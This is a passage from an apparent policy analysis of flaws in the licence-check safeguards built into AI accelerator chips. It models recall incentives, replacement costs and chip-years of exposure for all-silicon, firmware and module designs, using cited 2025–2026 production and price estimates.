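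| YubiKey FIPS Series | Owners | Available at once | Free replacement |
| Spectre | Owners and cloud customers | None | Mitigations |
| checkm8 | Owners whose phone someone else could handle | Newer models, at the owner's expense | No recall |
| Tegra X1 in the Switch | Nintendo and game publishers | Available within about 11 weeks | No recall |

The Switch is the closest match to an AI safeguard because some owners benefited from the flaw. A free exchange would have appealed least to owners who had bought or kept a console to run their own software on it.

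### The owner who wants to keep the flaw

An owner who cares only about money returns a flawed chip if *B* + *qF* > *G*. Here *B* is the benefit of accepting the replacement, *q* is the chance that the authorities catch an owner who keeps the old chip, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the extra value of a chip that no longer obeys its safeguard.

*G* was zero for most Pentium owners because nobody gains from wrong answers, so a free replacement was enough. For a smuggled AI chip that needs a licence, the flaw may be worth the full $30,000 price from earlier examples, because the chip would stop working without it. A replacement is worth nothing to the smuggler, who couldn't get a licence for that one either. If no inspector can reach the chip, *q* is close to zero, and threatening a fine won't change the result. The manufacturer could offer more than $30,000 in cash, but that would give smugglers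 a profit and encourage them to buy more chips.

By contrast, a legitimate company in a country with inspectors might face a 20% chance of discovery and a fine of $200,000 per chip. The expected fine, *qF*, would then be $40,000, and returning the chip would be the better choice. These figures are invented, but they show why a recall order needs inspections and a list of who has each chip.

A high return rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose that owners who gain from the flaw hold 5% of the flawed chips and return none, while the other owners return 90% of theirs. The recall brings in 85.5% of the chips, but about a third of the 14.5% still in use belong to the owners the safeguard was meant to stop. Even if every other owner complied, the manufacturer would have paid a great deal to recall 95% of the chips, and the owners who gain from the flaw would still have all of theirs.

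The law is little help with this. The corrective measures in the Cyber Resilience Act bind companies that make, import or sell a product, and a recall order doesn't oblige the owner to return it. A manufacturer isn't responsible under the Act if a user declines to install a security update. European authorities may have no power over chips smuggled into countries outside the EU.

Estonia suspended the certificates on its flawed ID cards instead of recalling them, so people had to update their cards before using them to bank or sign documents. The same approach suits AI safeguards that only report what a chip is doing. A regulator can stop accepting reports from flawed chips, so owners who need to prove what they are doing have to replace the chips or accept inspections. This gives the regulator no leverage over owners who don't need anyone's approval.

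Manufacturers have some influence over owners who plan to buy more chips. They could sell new chips only to customers who return or account for the flawed ones, which would raise *B* from the value of one replacement to the value of future supply. They could also lease chips and keep the right to take them back. Both arrangements have to be in the contract from the start. They would work with a large cloud company, but a buyer who gets chips through a chain of resellers never signs such a contract.

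A recall could make the problem worse if returned chips reached smugglers, because a flawed chip that anyone can unlock is worth more to them than a sound one. The manufacturer would need to record each chip's serial number on arrival and destroy the chip in front of an inspector, rather than repair it for resale or leave it with a recycling company.

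## A worked case: a flaw found after a million AI chips are in use

Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million AI accelerators that each need a current operating licence. Two years after the first sale, researchers publish a flaw that lets any owner disable the licence check. The cost of repair, and the time that chips run without a working check, depend on where the designer put it. The manufacturer might have chosen any of three designs:

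- In the all-silicon design, fixed circuits on the accelerator do all the checking, as in Petrie's embedded off-switches.
- In the firmware design, a small fixed root on the accelerator verifies signed firmware, and the firmware checks the licence.
- In the module design, a separate security chip on the circuit board checks the licence with fixed circuits of its own. The accelerator won't run without this module, and a technician can replace it.

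A million chips would be about one in twenty of those in use. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* cites a July 2026 New York Times report that data centres held about 20 million AI chips.

### Price and production in 2026

Morgan Stanley estimates that NVIDIA plans to charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each of its newest GPUs, Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. The $30,000 used in earlier examples is closer to the price of older chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists the H100 at $25,000 and the B200, from the Blackwell generation, at $37,000.

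Rubin's true price may be higher than $55,000. 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* that the investment bank Bernstein gives the same price but counts the GPU's built-in memory separately. That memory would add about $15,000 per GPU. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have also led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

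Annual production has to be estimated from several sources. Epoch AI's figures for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to 3.28 million NVIDIA AI chips. For the fourth quarter, Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, cites shipments equivalent to 2.96 million H100s. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so that is about 1.17 million chips if nearly all were Blackwells. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected shipments of high-end GPUs to grow by about 26% in 2026:

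(3.28 million + 1.17 million) × 1.26 ≈ 5.6 million chips

Two rough checks give higher numbers. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. According to Epoch AI's methodology, 80–85% of such revenue in recent years has come from computing products rather than networking. At $43,000 to $55,000 per chip, that share would equal 1.6 to 2.1 million chips in the quarter, or 6.3 to 8.5 million a year at that rate.

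The other check is a figure from October 2025, when NVIDIA's chief executive put demand for Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in 2025 and 2026 combined at 20 million, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia CEO announced impressive new metric, says Wells Fargo*. He probably counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the figure means about 10 million chips, with some 6.8 million left for 2026. An estimate of 6 million a year, or 500,000 a month, is therefore slightly cautious.

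### How long a flawed chip stays useful

A flaw in an old chip matters less once nobody can use that chip to develop the most advanced models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that old chips reach this point 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. It adds 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to change all the leading designs, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years for new integrated hardware to displace the old.

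These estimates date from April 2025, so they were 20 months old in December 2026. They rely on Epoch AI's data for the computing power of installed NVIDIA chips, and Petrie and Aarne warned that the estimated times would be longer if growth slowed. Growth seems to have sped up instead. Epoch earlier put the doubling time for NVIDIA's installed computing power at 10 months, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary source. Epoch now estimates that total capacity from all the main chip designers doubles every 7 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6 to 8 months.

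If an old generation of chips stops being useful once it falls to a certain share of all computing power, the time this takes is proportional to the time computing power takes to double. The published range of 2.7 to 3.9 years equals 3.2 to 4.7 doublings at 10 months each. If each doubling takes 7 months instead, the range falls to 1.9–2.7 years, and the total for new integrated hardware falls to 2.9–6.7 years.

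This adjustment is rough because the two doubling times cover different sets of chips, but there is other evidence of fast turnover. NVIDIA began shipping the B300 in mid-2025, and by early 2026 it made up most of the computing power the company was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The estimate of 1 to 4 years for changing designs was a rough guess, and newer sales data can't improve it. Ansari's April 2026 review repeats CNAS's older development estimate.

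Chips can stay in use long after newer ones replace them at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. A licence meant to control less demanding uses would have to work for longer than these estimates suggest.

### The assumptions

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chips (*N*) | 1,000,000, sold steadily over two years | Invented |
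| New accelerator | $55,000 | Morgan Stanley's estimate |
| Accelerator production | 500,000 a month, with a quarter available for replacements | Estimate above; the quarter is invented |
| Wait for corrected silicon | 6 months | Typical lead time for a deep change |
| Wait for corrected firmware | 52 days | Median for past BIOS fixes |
| Installation of firmware | At the next monthly licence renewal | Invented |
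| New module, fitted | $1,160 | 2% of the accelerator's price, plus an hour's labour at $60 |
| Time to fit a million modules | 6 months | Invented |
| Useful life after disclosure (*L*) | 3.3 years | Middle of the published 2.7 to 3.9 years |
| Owners who cooperate (*c*) | 95%, then 50% | Invented |

The module's price is the least certain figure. Petrie and Aarne guess that an added cost of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from decision-makers. These are limits on what buyers might accept, not estimates of what a module would cost.

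The case also assumes that sales of flawed chips stop on the day of disclosure. A new generation without the flaw launches that day but doesn't fit the old circuit boards, so replacements have to be corrected copies of the old chip. Owners who don't cooperate keep their flawed chips for as long as the chips are useful.

### The cost of replacing everything

The cost of a full replacement is the number of flawed chips times the price of the part that has to change.

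- All-silicon: 1,000,000 × $55,000 = $55 billion
- Module: 1,000,000 × $1,160 = $1.16 billion
- Firmware: no hardware cost, provided the fixed root is sound

Replacing the million accelerators would take two months of NVIDIA's entire output, at 500,000 a month, or eight months if only a quarter of that output were available. The other two designs would need no new accelerators, but the maker of the modules took two years to sell the first million and would have to make another million in six months. A purchase contract would need to reserve that extra capacity.

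At full price, a million replacements would cost $55 billion, which is about half of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for one quarter and about 116 times what Intel set aside for the Pentium flaw. Full price is the better measure when demand exceeds supply, because each free replacement is one fewer chip to sell. Making the replacements might cost about $14 billion, since NVIDIA keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs.

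The cost could also be higher if technicians can't replace the accelerators one by one. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs $7.8 million by Morgan Stanley's estimate and $9.1 million by Bernstein's, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At those prices, replacing all the racks that hold the million GPUs would cost $108 billion to $126 billion.

The cost and the delay grow in proportion to the number of flawed chips. By the estimates above, NVIDIA shipped about 10 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026. If all of them had the same flaw in their silicon, replacing them would cost $550 billion and take 20 months of NVIDIA's full output.

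### Chip-years without a working check

One chip running for a year without a working check is one chip-year of exposure. If cooperating owners wait *T* years on average for a repair, the total is:

*E* = *N* × [*cT* + (1 − *c*)*L*]

For the all-silicon design, owners wait six months for corrected chips, and the manufacturer then replaces them steadily over eight months. The average wait is 6 + 8/2 = 10 months, or 0.83 years. For firmware, it is 52 + 30/2 = 67 days, or 0.18 years. For the module, it is 6 + 6/2 = 9 months, or 0.75 years. With 95% cooperation, the all-silicon design gives:

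1,000,000 × (0.95 × 0.833 + 0.05 × 3.3) ≈ 957,000 chip-years

| Design and location of the flaw | Full replacement | Months of accelerator output | Chip-years, 95% cooperate | Chip-years, 50% cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-silicon, anywhere in the check | $55 billion | 2 | 957,000 | 2.07 million |
| Firmware design, in the firmware | None | 0 | 339,000 | 1.74 million |
| Firmware design, in the fixed root | $55 billion | 2 | 957,000 | 2.07 million |
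| Module design, anywhere in the module | $1.16 billion | 0 | 878,000 | 2.03 million |

If nobody repaired anything, the total would be 3.3 million. None of these figures includes the million chip-years before disclosure, when someone might already have been using the flaw.

With 95% cooperation and a flaw in the firmware, the firmware design is clearly the best. It needs no new hardware and has about a third of the all-silicon design's exposure. Replacing the module costs far less than replacing an accelerator but saves little time, because corrected modules also require new silicon. If the manufacturer kept a million spare modules of an independent design, at a cost of about $1.1 billion, the average wait would fall to three months and the exposure to about 403,000 chip-years.

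### When only half the owners cooperate

When half the owners cooperate, the firmware design's exposure is only 16% lower than the all-silicon design's. A quick fix helps only the owners who install it, and the other half account for 1.65 million chip-years of exposure in every design.

Those 1.65 million chip-years are also the most dangerous, because a cooperating owner who waits ten months for a new chip probably won't use the flaw in the meantime, although an intruder or a dishonest customer might. At 95% cooperation, owners who refuse the repair account for only 165,000 chip-years, but that number is also the same for every design.

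The designs rank in the same order with the newer growth data. With a useful life of 2.3 years instead of 3.3, the totals at 50% cooperation are 1.57 million chip-years for the all-silicon design, 1.53 million for the module and 1.24 million for firmware.

### When the flaw is in the fixed root

If the flaw is in the fixed root, the firmware design has no advantage over the all-silicon design, because the manufacturer has to replace the accelerators in both. The module is still cheaper to fix, because its root is on a part that a technician can swap for about 2% of the cost of replacing the accelerator.

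A manufacturer would have to pay for the module on every chip, whether or not anyone ever found a flaw. For a million chips, that is $1.1 billion. If the chance of a flaw in the fixed root is *p*, the module saves money on average when *p* × ($55 billion − $1.16 billion) is more than $1.1 billion, or when *p* is above about 2%. If the module cost 20% of the accelerator's price, *p* would have to be above 25%. Ten successive generations of Apple chips had a public boot ROM exploit, which suggests that the chance of a flaw is higher than 2%.

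This comparison assumes that someone would pay $55 billion for new accelerators. Nobody in the cases from Intel to Apple spent close to that, and a manufacturer facing such a bill would probably resist the recall or leave the chips as they were. The module's main benefit may be that it makes a full replacement cheap enough that someone would pay for it.

However, the module has two weaknesses. The accelerator needs some fixed circuitry that refuses to run without a valid module, and a flaw in that circuitry would lead to the same $55 billion bill. A separate part may also be easier to disconnect. Petrie and Aarne say this about hardware that manufacturers add to an existing accelerator, and suggest a secure enclosure as a possible defence.

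Suppose that every uncooperative owner defeated the module on the day of purchase. By the time of disclosure, their chips would have run unchecked for an average of one year. At 95% cooperation, this adds 50,000 chip-years of exposure, bringing the module design's total to 928,000, still slightly below the all-silicon design's. At 50% cooperation, it adds 500,000, and the module design has the highest exposure of the three, at 2.53 million. The module and all-silicon designs are equal at about 92% cooperation. Below that, a module without a strong enclosure gives more exposure than circuits inside the accelerator, although it remains much cheaper to replace.

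### Waiting for the next design

A manufacturer that refused to replace the accelerators could wait for newer ones to displace them. So far, the case has assumed that the next generation doesn't have the flaw, as was true for all three boot ROM flaws. If the next generation has it too, and correcting it means changing all the leading designs, the longer estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years applies.

Even if the regulator stopped all sales of flawed chips, the original million would then account for 3.7 to 7.9 million chip-years. If sales continued at the old rate of 500,000 a year, the manufacturer would add another 0.5 to 2 million flawed chips while it worked on the new design. With *D* years of design work, the total would be:

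1,000,000 × (*D* + *L*) + 500,000 × *D* × (*D*/2 + *L*)

This gives 5.3 million chip-years if *D* is 1 and *L* is 2.7, and 19.7 million if *D* is 4 and *L* is 3.9. Stopping sales would avoid the additional exposure but deprive honest buyers of up to 2 million chips.

For owners who mostly cooperate, the best choice combines two designs by putting the small fixed root in a replaceable module that accepts signed firmware. A firmware flaw would then need only an update and leave 339,000 chip-years of exposure at 95% cooperation. Repairing a flaw in the root would cost $1.16 billion instead of $55 billion. For chips likely to reach hostile owners, the designer should keep the check inside the accelerator, where it is harder to remove, and spend more on testing before production, because those owners won't accept a repair afterwards.
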